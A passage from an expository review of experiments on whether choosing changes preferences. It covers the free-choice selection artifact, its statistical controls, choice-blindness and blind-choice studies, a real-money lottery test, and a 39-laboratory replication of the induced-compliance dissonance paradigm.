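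Suppose each mug is truly worth either 5 or 7 to her, with equal chance, while the jug is worth 7 and the bowl 5. If the green mug is worth 7, she takes it over the bowl 90% of the time. If it is worth 5, she is indifferent and takes it half the time. When she takes it, there is therefore a 64% chance (0.9 out of 1.4) that it is worth 7, and its average value is 6.29. By the same reasoning, a blue mug that loses to the jug is worth 5.71 on average. The experimenters would find a spreading of 0.57, even though the mugs had the same average value before the choices and her preferences never changed.

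Izuma and Murayama point out that the artifact should shrink as the gap between the paired items' ratings grows, because people's choices become more predictable and reveal less about their preferences. Spreading in the experiment generally shrank as the gap grew, which they read as a sign of the artifact. But dissonance theory also predicts less spreading after easy choices, so the pattern fits both explanations.

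A further analysis, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a robustness check, answers the objection better. They kept every set of items and labeled each one by the choice they had expected, whatever the person chose. In the example, the green mug counts as chosen even if she took the bowl. Both mugs are then worth 6 on average, so with fixed preferences the expected spreading is zero. They still found significant spreading.

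Selection cannot produce this result, because no choice affects how the experimenters label an item or whether they include it. But the check cannot measure the effect's true size, because some of the labels are wrong. In the example, the woman follows the expected pattern 70% of the time, so 30% of the labels are wrong. If choosing raises the rating of whatever she takes and lowers the rating of whatever she rejects by the same amount, the wrong labels cancel part of the effect, and only 40% of it remains in the average (0.7 − 0.3).

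Seeing the two items side by side, rather than choosing between them, could still explain the change. Chance decided whether a mug was paired with something better or something worse, and that pairing determined the choice. Perhaps the blue mug looked shabby next to the jug, and the woman would have come to like it less even if she had only looked at them. An extra group that saw the same pairs without choosing would test this.

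### Reading the ratings backwards

Researchers can also look for an effect of choosing without a separate control group. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe their 2023 analysis of data from several earlier studies. They calculated spreading in reverse, from the ratings after the choice to the ratings before it.

If preferences are fixed and people are equally careless both times they rate, the two sets of ratings are interchangeable. In the mug example, people who rate both mugs equally the first time will rate the chosen one 0.6 higher the second time. If we instead select people who rate both mugs equally the second time, they should have rated the chosen one 0.6 higher the first time.

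If choosing changes preferences, it breaks this symmetry by moving the second ratings toward the choice while leaving the first ratings unchanged. The forward gap then becomes larger than the backward one. Lee and Pezzulo report that the later ratings contained more information about people's choices than the earlier ones. They conclude that spreading probably has a psychological source as well as a statistical one.

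The reversed analysis can mislead if people rate more accurately the second time, perhaps because they have by then seen all the items. Their second ratings would then predict their choices better even if their preferences never changed. The choose-last control handles this well because both groups have had the same practice at rating, but it assumes that early and late choices are equally informative. The reversed analysis doesn't need that assumption because it uses the same choice for both directions. Since the two methods have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that their results point in the same direction.

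### The corrected estimates

In their 2013 review, Izuma and Murayama combined four effects from experiments that they thought had dealt with the artifact properly. Two were from Chen and Risen, one was from a brain-imaging experiment that Izuma and Murayama had run with colleagues using the choose-last control, and one was from an experiment in which people only believed they were choosing. The average was d = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42).

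None of the four effects was significant on its own by the usual two-tailed test, although three came close. Combined, they were significant because they varied no more than chance would produce (p = .89). Four effects are still very few. To calculate one of them, Izuma and Murayama also needed the correlation between people's scores in two conditions, which they had to take from the imaging experiment.

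Eight years later, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman had much more data. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, they pooled 43 studies with a total of 2,191 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They used several methods of analysis, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish only successful results, explained the effect.

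| Estimate | Effects or studies | d | 95% interval | Share of people above the comparison group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenworthy and colleagues (older dissonance experiments, uncorrected) | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 73% |
| Izuma and Murayama | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 | 60% |
| Enisman and colleagues | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 | 66% |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

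The two corrected estimates are compatible, since their intervals overlap and the smaller set of studies was too imprecise to rule out 0.40. The estimate from the larger set deserves more weight. If it is right, the effect is about two thirds of the older figure, though this comparison is rough because the older figure also covers dissonance experiments other than free choice.

In Chen and Risen's second study, an effect of 0.40 would amount to about one place in a ranking of fifteen prints. For example, the chosen print might rise by half a place and the rejected one fall by half. A shift that small would rarely overturn a clear preference, but it could easily separate two options that were equally liked at first, which is the case that matters for hardening.

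Some caution about publication bias is still sensible. The 43 studies had an average of 51 participants. With separate groups, a researcher needs about 100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, and about 230 in each if the true effect is 0.26. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) planned a related experiment around an effect of 0.2 and calculated that they needed 650 people. Small studies can be efficient if each person makes some choices between the ratings and others after them, as Chen and Risen recommend. But their results also vary more by chance, which makes it easier for lucky results to be published, and statistical tests for publication bias often miss moderate amounts of it.

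### What happens to the older findings

Some older claims about when choosing changes preferences, or for whom, could still be artifacts even with an overall effect above zero. For example, researchers had reported that Japanese participants show less spreading than North Americans after a personal choice, and that people show less spreading after an exercise that affirms their self-worth. Chen and Risen concede that fixed preferences do not obviously predict either result. Fixed preferences could still produce both if the artifact is smaller in one group than in the other. It would be smaller if people in that group rank the items more consistently, because their rankings then contain less error for the choice to correct. It would also be smaller if they choose for reasons other than their own tastes, such as what others would approve of, because their choices then reveal less about those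 tastes.

Chen and Risen suggest checking older data for signs that the artifact differed between the two groups. A difference is less plausible if both groups contradicted their first ranking equally often when choosing, and if their two rankings of the other items were equally well correlated. It would be better to add a condition for each group in which participants choose only after ranking the items twice.

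Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less vulnerable to this artifact. As Izuma and Murayama note, both groups should have similar amounts of noise, and therefore similar artifacts, unless the treatment changed how carefully people rated or chose. This makes Jecker's experiment with the hit records more informative than most from its period. All three groups of girls chose before rating the records again, so selection should have affected them about equally. If chance decided which girls received both records, selection cannot easily explain why ratings shifted only among those who received one.

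The artifact causes the most trouble for studies of individual differences. Subtracting the average artifact gives the average effect, but not how much any one person changed, because some people's ratings and choices are noisier than others'. Using data from their imaging experiment, Izuma and Murayama estimated that differences between people in ordinary spreading explain only about 28% of the differences in real preference change. When researchers correlate spreading with a personality trait or with activity in part of the brain, the differences in spreading they rely on are therefore mostly noise.

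They see another sign of the problem in the meta-analysis by Kenworthy and colleagues, where guilt accounted for the size of the effect in every kind of dissonance experiment except free choice. We might expect this if much of the free-choice effect was a statistical artifact.

### What the choose-last control cannot rule out

The subtraction works only if the artifact is the same size in both groups, which requires early and late choices to follow people's preferences equally closely. Suppose people in the mug example take the better mug 80% of the time when they choose between the ratings, but boredom lowers that to 70% when they choose at the end. The artifact is then 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, and the difference of 0.2 would look like an effect of choosing. If practice instead made the late choices 90% accurate, the artifact in that group would be 0.8, and the subtraction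 would hide 0.2 points of a real effect.

Chen and Risen looked for such a difference in Study 1 and did not find one. Choices contradicted the first ranking for 30% of the choose-between group and 28% of the choose-last group, and contradicted the second ranking for 13% and 10%, respectively. But groups of 40 were too small to reveal a modest difference, and Chen and Risen say that a proper test would need a more detailed model of how people choose. The risk of a difference grows with the delay between the original choice and the control choice. In a follow-up by Tali Sharot and colleagues, that delay was three years, and Izuma and Murayama doubt that the two choices were equally noisy.

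Preferences might also drift for reasons unrelated to choosing, and the choose-last control works best when preferences are stable and the errors follow the same pattern throughout. Chen and Risen tried to show that their students' rankings differed partly because of error, not only because the students had changed their minds. They reasoned that if rankings measured preferences perfectly, the first ranking should not help predict a choice once the second was known, but they reported that it did.

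Their counts do not support this. Among the 31 choose-last students whose second ranking kept the seventh print ahead, 28 (90%) chose the seventh. Among the nine whose second ranking put the ninth print ahead, eight (89%) chose the ninth. If the first ranking still carried information, students should have followed their second ranking noticeably more often when the first agreed with it. A group of nine students is too small to show that preferences drifted, but the counts give no support to the claim that they did not. The rankings probably contain some error in any case, but it is still unknown how much of the movement was error and how much was a real change of mind.

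A more basic limitation is that choosing between the two prints before the second ranking also gave the choose-between group an extra occasion to compare them carefully. Lee and Pezzulo give an example of how comparison alone could change ratings. Someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange highly because both taste good. Asked to choose between them, she finds that taste does not settle it, thinks about health, and takes the orange. When she rates them again, she is still thinking about health and rates the orange higher. Having to decide really did change her ratings, but she may have nothing to justify. The change could have happened before she chose, and she might have changed her ratings in the same way if she had weighed the two foods without choosing either.

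The control also relies on self-reports. Chen and Risen told the students that the second ranking was not a memory test and to go by what they liked at that moment. Even so, a student who remembered choosing the Kandinsky might have moved it up to look consistent, without liking it more. The choose-last group had not yet chosen, so subtracting that group's result would leave this shift in the measured effect of choosing.

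## Experiments that assign the choice

Researchers can also avoid the selection artifact by using an assigned choice, in which the experimenter determines which option a person gets. The outcome then doesn't depend on her preferences. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the woman in the earlier example leaves with the blue mug or the green one. On average, women who get the blue mug liked it no better beforehand than women who get the green one. If preferences stay fixed, the expected spreading is zero, and there is no artifact to subtract.

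This design is the closest of them all to a near-tie settled by accident. In an ordinary free-choice experiment, people usually have some slight reason for what they pick, even when they rate the options equally. When the experiment assigns the choice, the merits of the options don't affect the outcome. If people still come to prefer what they got, the cause must be something that happened afterwards, such as believing they had chosen it.

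That belief is hard to create. When Brehm simply gave women a product, their ratings did not change. Risen and Chen, quoted in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), say that researchers in such experiments must really control the choice and must not manipulate preferences directly. Most experimenters have controlled the choice by deceiving people about what they chose.

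### Holidays that nobody saw

In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked 21 adults to imagine vacationing at each of 80 destinations the next year and to rate how happy they would be there, from 1 (unhappy) to 6 (extremely happy). The researchers then told participants that the study was about subliminal decision making and showed them a real article on it from the same laboratory. They told them that on each trial two destinations would flash side by side, too briefly to see, and that they should press a button for the one they preferred.

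In fact, only strings of symbols appeared, for two thousandths of a second. After the participant pressed left or right, the computer displayed two destinations, such as Greece and Thailand, with a star above the one on the side she had picked. In about three quarters of the trials, she had earlier given both destinations the same rating. She then rated all 80 destinations again.

Ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose (p < .03), while ratings of the "rejected" ones stayed the same. The rise was small, at most about a tenth of a point on the six-point scale, judging from the published chart. The difference between the two changes is a better test than the rise alone, because anything else that shifted the ratings should have affected both sets of destinations. That difference was not significant on the usual two-tailed test (p < .10).

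Two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, watched a computer pick the destinations and pressed a button to show which one it had picked. One of these groups also saw the symbol strings, in case the strings looked like censored swear words and gave the choices more emotional weight. Neither group's ratings changed. In a regression on all three groups, ratings rose only for destinations that participants believed they had chosen themselves. However, Sharot and colleagues ran the groups as separate experiments and do not report assigning people to them at random. They also used a stepwise procedure to choose which terms to keep in the regression, which tends to make the remaining results look more certain than they are.

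Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the design escapes the selection problem. Sharot told Medical Xpress, in *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (2010), that the effect was "much smaller than what we usually see when we do non-blind choice". We should expect a smaller effect if ordinary free-choice experiments combine a real effect with an artifact. But the blind choice also involved no comparison between the destinations. Johansson and colleagues report Holden's objection that a decision without any comparison is too far from real decision making to count as a choice.

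The participants' beliefs about their choices also limit what we can conclude. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, point out that the procedure made people think they had picked the option they truly liked. A woman who saw the star above Thailand had been told, in effect, that some hidden part of her mind preferred Thailand. On Bem's self-perception account, that gives her a reason to raise her rating, whereas an outcome she knew came from a coin toss would not. Sharot and colleagues suggest that people probably also become more committed after tossing a coin or sticking a pin in a map, but they did not test this. The results from their computer-choice groups, who had no reason to see the outcome as their own preference, do not support the idea.

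Géraldine Coppin and colleagues tried another form of blind choice in 2012, which Johansson and colleagues describe. Before each trial, participants decided whether to pay to smell an odor without knowing which one was coming, and they had enough money to pay on half of the trials. They later rated the odors they had paid for as more pleasant and the free ones as less pleasant. Selection cannot explain this, because participants didn't know which odor they were buying. But they chose whether to spend money, not which of two odors to have, so they may have changed their ratings to justify the expense, which is the explanation Johansson and colleagues prefer.

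### Children, monkeys and infants

In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, Egan, Bloom and Santos (2009) answered the statistical critique with a blind version of their sticker experiment. They tested 96 four-year-olds with three toys that differed only in color. The experimenter put two toys in one stocking and the third in another. Half of the children reached into the first stocking without looking and chose a toy. For the other half, the experimenter pulled one toy toward the top and asked the child to take it. A second experimenter, who did not know which stocking had originally held two toys, then asked every child to choose between the toy left in the first stocking and the toy in the other.

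Of the 48 children who had chosen, 32 (67%) took the toy from the other stocking, compared with 17 of the 48 who had not chosen (35%). The difference is statistically significant, and color preferences cannot explain it because the first choice was blind.

Risen and Chen objected that the second choice was also blind, so it cannot measure which toy a child liked, and Izuma and Murayama agree. The two groups clearly behaved differently, but the children may have been reacting to the stockings rather than the toys. A child who has just rummaged in one stocking might want to try the other. Almost half of the difference also came from the control group, whose choices should have split evenly but leaned toward the leftover toy. Egan and colleagues suggest that these children wanted what the experimenter had kept from them, a complication that also affected the monkeys in the earlier study.

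The experimenters gave seven capuchin monkeys the illusion of choice. An experimenter showed a monkey two Skittles of different colors and pretended to bury both in a box of wood shavings, but secretly kept one. The monkey searched and found the only candy there. The experimenter then pretended to pull the other from the shavings, so that the monkey seemed to have chosen between them. In the control condition, the experimenter openly buried only one candy. Each monkey then made ten choices between the color it had not received and a new color.

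The monkeys took the new color 60% of the time after the illusory choice and 49% of the time in the control condition. Egan and colleagues report p = .03 for the difference, but their figures match a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test gives about .07. Risen and Chen also objected that the ten test choices could have changed what the monkeys wanted. That makes the 60% a poor estimate of the first choice's effect, but it does not obviously explain the gap, since the monkeys made ten test choices in both conditions. The study's main weakness is that it tested only seven monkeys.

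*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (Silver et al., 2020) describes seven experiments with 189 babies who could not yet talk. In the basic procedure, an infant chose one of two toys, then chose between the rejected toy and a new one. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the infants reliably chose the new toy. When the researchers decided which toy the infant would play with first, this preference disappeared.

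The design is the same as in the original sticker experiment, so fixed preferences again predict both results. Up to two thirds of infants should take the new toy after choosing for themselves, and about half should after a researcher picks at random. The control counts against a simple attraction to novelty, because the new toy was just as new when the researchers made the first choice. Silver and colleagues also conclude that existing attitudes toward the toys did not produce the pattern, but this comparison cannot rule them out. An experiment avoids the artifact only if the infant's tastes could not have guided its first choice.

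### Swapped faces

Johansson and colleagues assign the outcome after the person has made a real choice. They use choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given the option they rejected, and often explain why they chose it. In the first such experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and explained their choice, but the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other face. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of these swaps when they happened, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment.

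To find out whether a swap changes later preferences, Johansson and colleagues showed 40 participants, mostly students, 15 pairs of photographs of women. For six of the pairs, participants explained their choice while holding the photograph, rated that face from 1 to 10, and then rated the other. In three of those six, they were holding the face they had rejected. Next, they chose from all 15 pairs again, this time without swaps. Finally, they rated every face separately.

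Participants noticed 11% of the 120 swaps immediately and another 9% when they rated the original face. Johansson and colleagues counted a further 13% as detected because participants said afterwards that something had seemed strange. The other two thirds went unnoticed.

Participants picked their original choice again 93% of the time when the faces had not been swapped, but only 57% of the time after a swap. After undetected swaps, they did so 44% of the time, so they more often chose the face they had first turned down. The 57% figure is safer because it includes every swap. People probably notice a swap more readily when they have a strong preference. If so, leaving out the detected swaps would leave a sample with weaker preferences, much as Brehm's exclusions filtered women by what they chose.

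The change also appeared in the separate ratings at the end. Without a swap, people rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points above the other. After a swap, the gap was 0.2 points, mostly because people rated the originally rejected face higher. Johansson and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.73 and contrast it with the pooled estimate of 0.26 from Izuma and Murayama's review.

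The two figures measure different things. Participants whose photographs were not swapped had also held a photograph, explained their choice and praised the face, which probably strengthened their original preference. This experiment therefore compares people pushed toward one face with people pushed toward the other, whereas an experiment with a choose-last control compares people pushed in one direction with people not pushed. If the two pushes here were equally strong, each accounts for about half of the difference, or half a point on the ten-point scale and a d of about 0.37. This rough conversion puts the result close to the 0.40 that Enisman and colleagues found across 43 studies.

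Looking at a face for longer might also make it more attractive, since people tend to like things more as they become familiar with them, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Johansson and colleagues tested this with another 40 people. Half went through the swapping procedure without the ratings. The other half looked at one of the two photographs for ten seconds, knowing whether it was the one they had chosen. The table shows how often people in both experiments repeated their original choice.

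| Experiment and procedure | After receiving the chosen face | After receiving the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: explained and rated | 93% | 57% (swapped) |
| Second experiment: explained only | 83% | 62% (swapped) |
| Second experiment: looked only | 88% | 78% (openly given) |

People who received a swapped face repeated their choice less often than people who knowingly looked at the rejected one (62% against 78%, p < .05). Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure to the rejected face cannot be the mechanism, but this second experiment was too small to rule out a contribution. Looking at the rejected face instead of the chosen one lowered repetition by 10 points, and swapping lowered it by about 22. The difference between those drops is 12 points, with a standard error of about 10 even if we treat every trial as independent. Exposure probably does not explain the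 much larger drop in the first experiment.

Participants also had to say why they had chosen the face in their hands. They had to look for something good about it, which might have changed their opinion even if they had never believed they chose it. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the explanation. If giving the explanation caused the change, the experiment only partly meets Risen and Chen's second requirement.

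Johansson and colleagues argue that people who miss a swap did have a preference beforehand, because the same people chose very consistently when nobody interfered. Independent raters had also judged the faces in some of the six pairs to be well over a point apart in attractiveness, so not all the pairs were near-ties. However, the 93% consistency figure comes from people who had already explained and rated their choice, which limits the argument. The figure was 83% among people who had only explained their choice, though the two groups contained different people.

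### Choosing and believing that one chose

False feedback about a choice can make what a person thinks she chose differ from what she actually chose. In Luo and Yu's *The Spreading of Alternatives* (2016), participants chose between faces they had rated equally and then rated them again. During the second rating, they received true, false or no feedback about which face they had chosen. True feedback increased the spreading of the ratings, and false feedback reduced it. Luo and Yu conclude that the actual choice and the perceived choice both matter.

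Their evidence about perceived choice is more secure than their evidence about actual choice. The feedback did not depend on what a participant liked, so selection cannot explain its effect. But participants made the actual choices themselves, so the selection artifact could explain the apparent effect of those choices.

Other researchers doubt that even the belief is necessary. *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice (2019)* reports three studies in which spreading occurred even though people neither chose nor thought they had. It suggests that people can rationalize an outcome much as they rationalize a choice. Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2024) have since released a working paper with the same title. The claim fits Festinger's toy demonstration but is harder to reconcile with Brehm's gift group and Sharot's computer-choice groups, whose ratings did not change. If the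 claim is right, those control groups may have had too little reason to think about what they got.

### Swapped moral and political answers

People might hold their values more firmly than their tastes in faces or holidays. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a paper survey about moral principles and dilemmas then in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of the answers each participant had just given, then recorded whether participants would endorse and defend the reversed opinions.

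Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many argued coherently and unequivocally for the opposite of their original position. Johansson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same technique, used a week before a national election, strongly influenced how people intended to vote.

A person can defend a reversed answer without adopting it. She might trust the form more than her memory, or assume that she misread the question, and argue for the answer because the experimenter asked her to. To show that her attitude has changed, researchers need to ask again later. Early studies of choice blindness rarely waited long before doing so. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe the known shifts in preference as appearing within seconds of the choice.

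Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed people for longer. In the first of two experiments, 140 participants gave their opinions on prominent political issues. According to 1Cademy's summary, *False Beliefs and Confabulation's Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes*, the researchers then showed participants some of their answers, after secretly altering half of them. One group only had to acknowledge each answer, while the other also had to give reasons for it. Everyone then answered the original questions again, plus six new ones, and did so once more a week later.

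The false answers changed people's attitudes, and researchers could still measure the change a week later. Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues (2016) had already reported the same kind of change in a conference paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*. In his dissertation, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg singles out confabulation, the reasons people gave for the false answers, as an important part of how their attitudes changed.

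If giving reasons matters this much, an arbitrary outcome may influence a person more when she has to defend it than when she merely accepts it. But people who give reasons for an opinion also think about what supports it. They might have moved toward it even if they had written the same arguments as an exercise, knowing the view was not their own. The group that only acknowledged the altered answers gives a cleaner test of the effect of the false belief alone.

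These studies are the most relevant to conflicts between values, but their participants rated their agreement with separate statements and did not have to give anything up. They acquired a false belief about their own opinion, and had no rejected alternative that they needed to think less of.

### Lotteries with real money

The main evidence against an effect of assigned choice comes from the economists Alós-Ferrer and Granic. They objected that earlier experiments used vaguely described options, hypothetical choices and deception, and that most measured ratings instead of later choices. They designed an experiment without these features, had a journal review the plan before collecting data, and published the results online in 2021.

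They made the first choice so obvious that almost everyone would choose the same way. One of their eight target lotteries, for example, paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants had to choose between it and a lottery that paid the same amounts but gave only a 27% chance of £4.70, so they should take the target. For other participants, the alternative gave a 37% chance of £4.70, so they should reject the target. A random draw assigned each participant the same kind of comparison for all eight targets.

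Each participant then chose between every target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. One choice, for instance, was between the target above and a lottery that paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes people want it more, those who had taken the targets in the first stage should take them more often in the second. At the end, the computer drew one of each participant's sixteen choices at random and played the chosen lottery for real money. Participants earned an average of £3.09 for under seven minutes' work.

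Alós-Ferrer and Granic recruited 720 people from the United Kingdom and had usable data from 718. As planned, they excluded anyone who had taken a plainly worse lottery, which removed 132 and left 586. On average, people who had chosen the targets in the first stage took them in 6.05 of the eight later choices, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them (p = .37). In a separate group that had never seen the targets before, the average was 6.06, so familiarity did not make them more attractive either.

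The exclusions do not explain the result. People made the obvious mistake in about 5% of choices whether the target was the better or the worse lottery, and an analysis that kept everyone also found no effect. The result also did not depend on how the experimenters built the alternatives. In one version, they made each alternative either worse than both lotteries in the later choice or better than both. This addressed the possibility that a slightly worse alternative makes the target look good by comparison.

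With 586 people, the experiment had about a 76% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, the size Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned for, and about a 92% chance of detecting one of d = 0.26. If the pooled estimates apply to choices between lotteries, the experiment was therefore unlikely to miss an effect that large by chance alone.

That condition matters because four of the eight later choices were easy. People chose the target 86% to 98% of the time in those pairs, so a slight increase in its appeal could hardly have changed the outcome. In the four hard pairs, people chose the target 60% of the time if they had chosen it earlier and 58% of the time if they had rejected it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic estimated that the effect of the earlier choice was 2.7 percentage points larger in the hard pairs than in the easy ones. The standard error was also 2.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval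 runs from about −3 to 8 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on close decisions, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### Why the lotteries might differ from the faces

One possible explanation is that people have more to imagine about a holiday than about a lottery. A person who thinks she chose Thailand can start to picture the beaches, while a lottery's amounts and probabilities are fully described on the screen. But clear descriptions do not guarantee settled preferences. Slovic's gamblers knew every amount and probability, and they still priced one bet higher after choosing the other. In the hard pairs here, participants were divided over which lottery was better, so many may have been close to indifferent.

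Real stakes are another possible explanation, since people might answer carelessly when nothing depends on it. But if stakes removed the effect, promising participants the print they chose should have reduced it in Chen and Risen's experiment, and their results gave no sign of that. The stakes in the lottery experiment were also weaker than they appear, because each choice had only a one-in-sixteen chance of counting and participants did not learn which one counted until the end. On Festinger's account, they therefore had little to justify when they made their later choices.

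The most likely reason seems to be that the first choice was obvious. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same amount learns only that she prefers more money to less, so on Bem's account she has no reason to infer a special liking for that lottery. Dissonance theory doesn't predict a change either, because the rejected lottery had no advantage to give up. A participant who thinks she picked Thailand over Greece, however, doesn't know why she picked it and can see what she has missed.

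Alós-Ferrer and Granic reply that other researchers have described the effect as following from choice itself, even when the choice is uninformative. If so, it should have appeared in their experiment, and anyone who says it requires a tradeoff is adding a condition. They concede that tradeoffs might be necessary and that their design cannot test this. Their result is a serious problem for the claim that merely picking something makes people want it. It is much weaker evidence about near-ties, in which each option has something the other lacks and the person cannot point to an obvious reason for her choice.

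## Dissonance tested by other means: essays against one's own view and the doomsday group

The usual explanation for spreading is that people want to justify what they chose. Free-choice experiments test that motive poorly because, even without the selection artifact, comparing the options closely could produce spreading by itself. Dissonance researchers have therefore relied heavily on another design, in which people act against an opinion they already hold.

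In an induced-compliance experiment, a researcher gets people to argue for a position they reject and then measures their attitude toward it. A student who opposes higher tuition fees might write an essay giving reasons to raise them. According to dissonance theory, the essay conflicts with her opinion, and since she can't take the essay back, she should move her opinion toward it. Later versions of the theory add that she will do this only if she freely chose to write the essay. If someone told her to write it, the instruction explains her behavior and she has nothing to justify.

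"Choice" has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in free-choice experiments, where people pick between two attractive things they like almost equally. Here the student decides only whether to write the essay, and she usually has a clear opinion on its topic beforehand.

### Why selection is less of a problem

In these experiments, the researcher decides which position students will argue for, and nearly all of them agree to write. We therefore learn very little about a student's opinion from the fact that she wrote the essay, whereas we can infer that a woman who took the blue mug probably liked it. The researcher also assigns students to conditions at random, so the groups should start with the same opinions on average.

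Refusals bring back the selection problem. Suppose that 75 of every 100 students rate a fee increase 2 on a nine-point scale, the other 25 rate it 1, and nobody's opinion ever changes. In the group told to write the essay, everyone does, and the average rating afterwards is 1.75. In the group that is free to refuse, the 25 who rated the increase 1 refuse. If the researcher drops them, the remaining students average 2. The second group seems more favorable to the increase only because its least favorable students were dropped.

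Researchers traditionally excluded people who refused to write the essay or who included an argument for their own side. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) say this could remove around 20% of the people in a condition, so they kept them in their main analysis.

### The early experiments

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. The people paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting, while those paid $20 did not change their opinion. This surprised psychologists who expected larger rewards to have larger effects. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the people paid $1 reduced the conflict between what they had said and what they believed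 by deciding that the task had been fairly interesting.

Because the payments allowed other explanations, later researchers kept the reward constant and varied how free people felt to refuse. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a typical experiment of this kind in 1983. They recruited 30 students who had opposed a campus alcohol ban in a survey one to three weeks earlier, and divided them into three groups of ten. One group wrote in favor of the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, and another wrote in favor of it without being given a choice. The third group was free to refuse and wrote against the ban.

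The students who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes more than either other group. Vaidis and colleagues calculate an effect size of d = 2.40 (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 3.37). If scores follow a bell curve, this means about 99% of one group would score above the other group's average. Meta-analyses of induced compliance found smaller but still substantial effects. Kenworthy and colleagues estimated 0.81 in 2011, the highest figure for any type of dissonance experiment they covered, and Kim and colleagues estimated 0.51 in 2014.

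Small studies probably inflated these averages. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 earlier experiments that used essays and varied people's freedom to refuse. The median experiment had 13.5 people per condition, and the largest had 70. None of the experiments had a plan registered in advance.

With 14 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more. If the true effect were 0.43, a typical figure for social psychology, an experiment of that size would detect it only about one time in five. Given the risk of publication bias, a pooled estimate of 0.81 is therefore weak evidence that the effect is that large.

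### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on Croyle and Cooper's experiment. A journal reviewed and accepted their design before they collected any data, and 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The main analysis included 3,822 of them. Most of those excluded had guessed the purpose of the study or would not be affected by a new policy because they did not expect to be at the same university the next year.

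The policy was a tuition increase in most laboratories, harder exams in one, and 6 a.m. classes in another. Students at 37 of the laboratories rated the policy at least a week beforehand, among questions on other topics. When they came in, they read that a university committee was considering the policy and would base its decision on arguments from students.

The researchers then assigned students to one of three conditions.

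- **High choice:** An experimenter reminded the student that taking part was completely voluntary. The student agreed aloud, signed a form and wrote arguments for the policy.
- **Low choice:** The experimenter simply told the student to begin, and the student wrote arguments for the policy.
- **Neutral essay:** The student received the same reminder and form as in the high-choice condition, but wrote about other topics that future committees should investigate.

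The neutral essay was a better comparison than Croyle and Cooper's third condition, in which students argued for their own opinion. Arguing for an opinion may strengthen it, which would exaggerate the difference between these students and those who argued against their own views.

Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs and then rated the policy again. The table gives the average answers. Support for the policy and freedom to decline are on nine-point scales, and the two feelings on five-point scales.

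| | High choice | Low choice | Neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support before the essay | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support after the essay | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who received the reminder felt considerably freer to decline (d = 0.77 between the high-choice and low-choice conditions), but the reminder made almost no difference to their attitudes.

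| High choice compared with | Measure | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low choice | Support after the essay | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Low choice | Change in support | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
| Neutral essay | Support after the essay | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Neutral essay | Change in support | 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.41 |

This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small study, because the researchers had planned for at least 1,760 participants, enough to detect an effect of freedom as small as 0.20, and analyzed more than twice that number. Even the higher of the two upper limits, 0.11, is about a fifth of the lower pooled estimate. The effects did not differ significantly between laboratories, although the test came fairly close to significance (p = .07).

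Vaidis and colleagues then repeated the analysis in the traditional way, leaving out 390 people who had refused to write or had not followed the instructions. This removed 11% of the high-choice group but only 6% of the low-choice group. It moved the high-choice group's support after the essay from 0.06 points below the low-choice group's to 0.03 points above it. The shift is tiny and could be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if the strongest opponents were more likely to drop out when they felt free to. At a laboratory in Oman, 40 students refused to write the essay, and the researchers excluded the whole laboratory under a rule they had set in advance.

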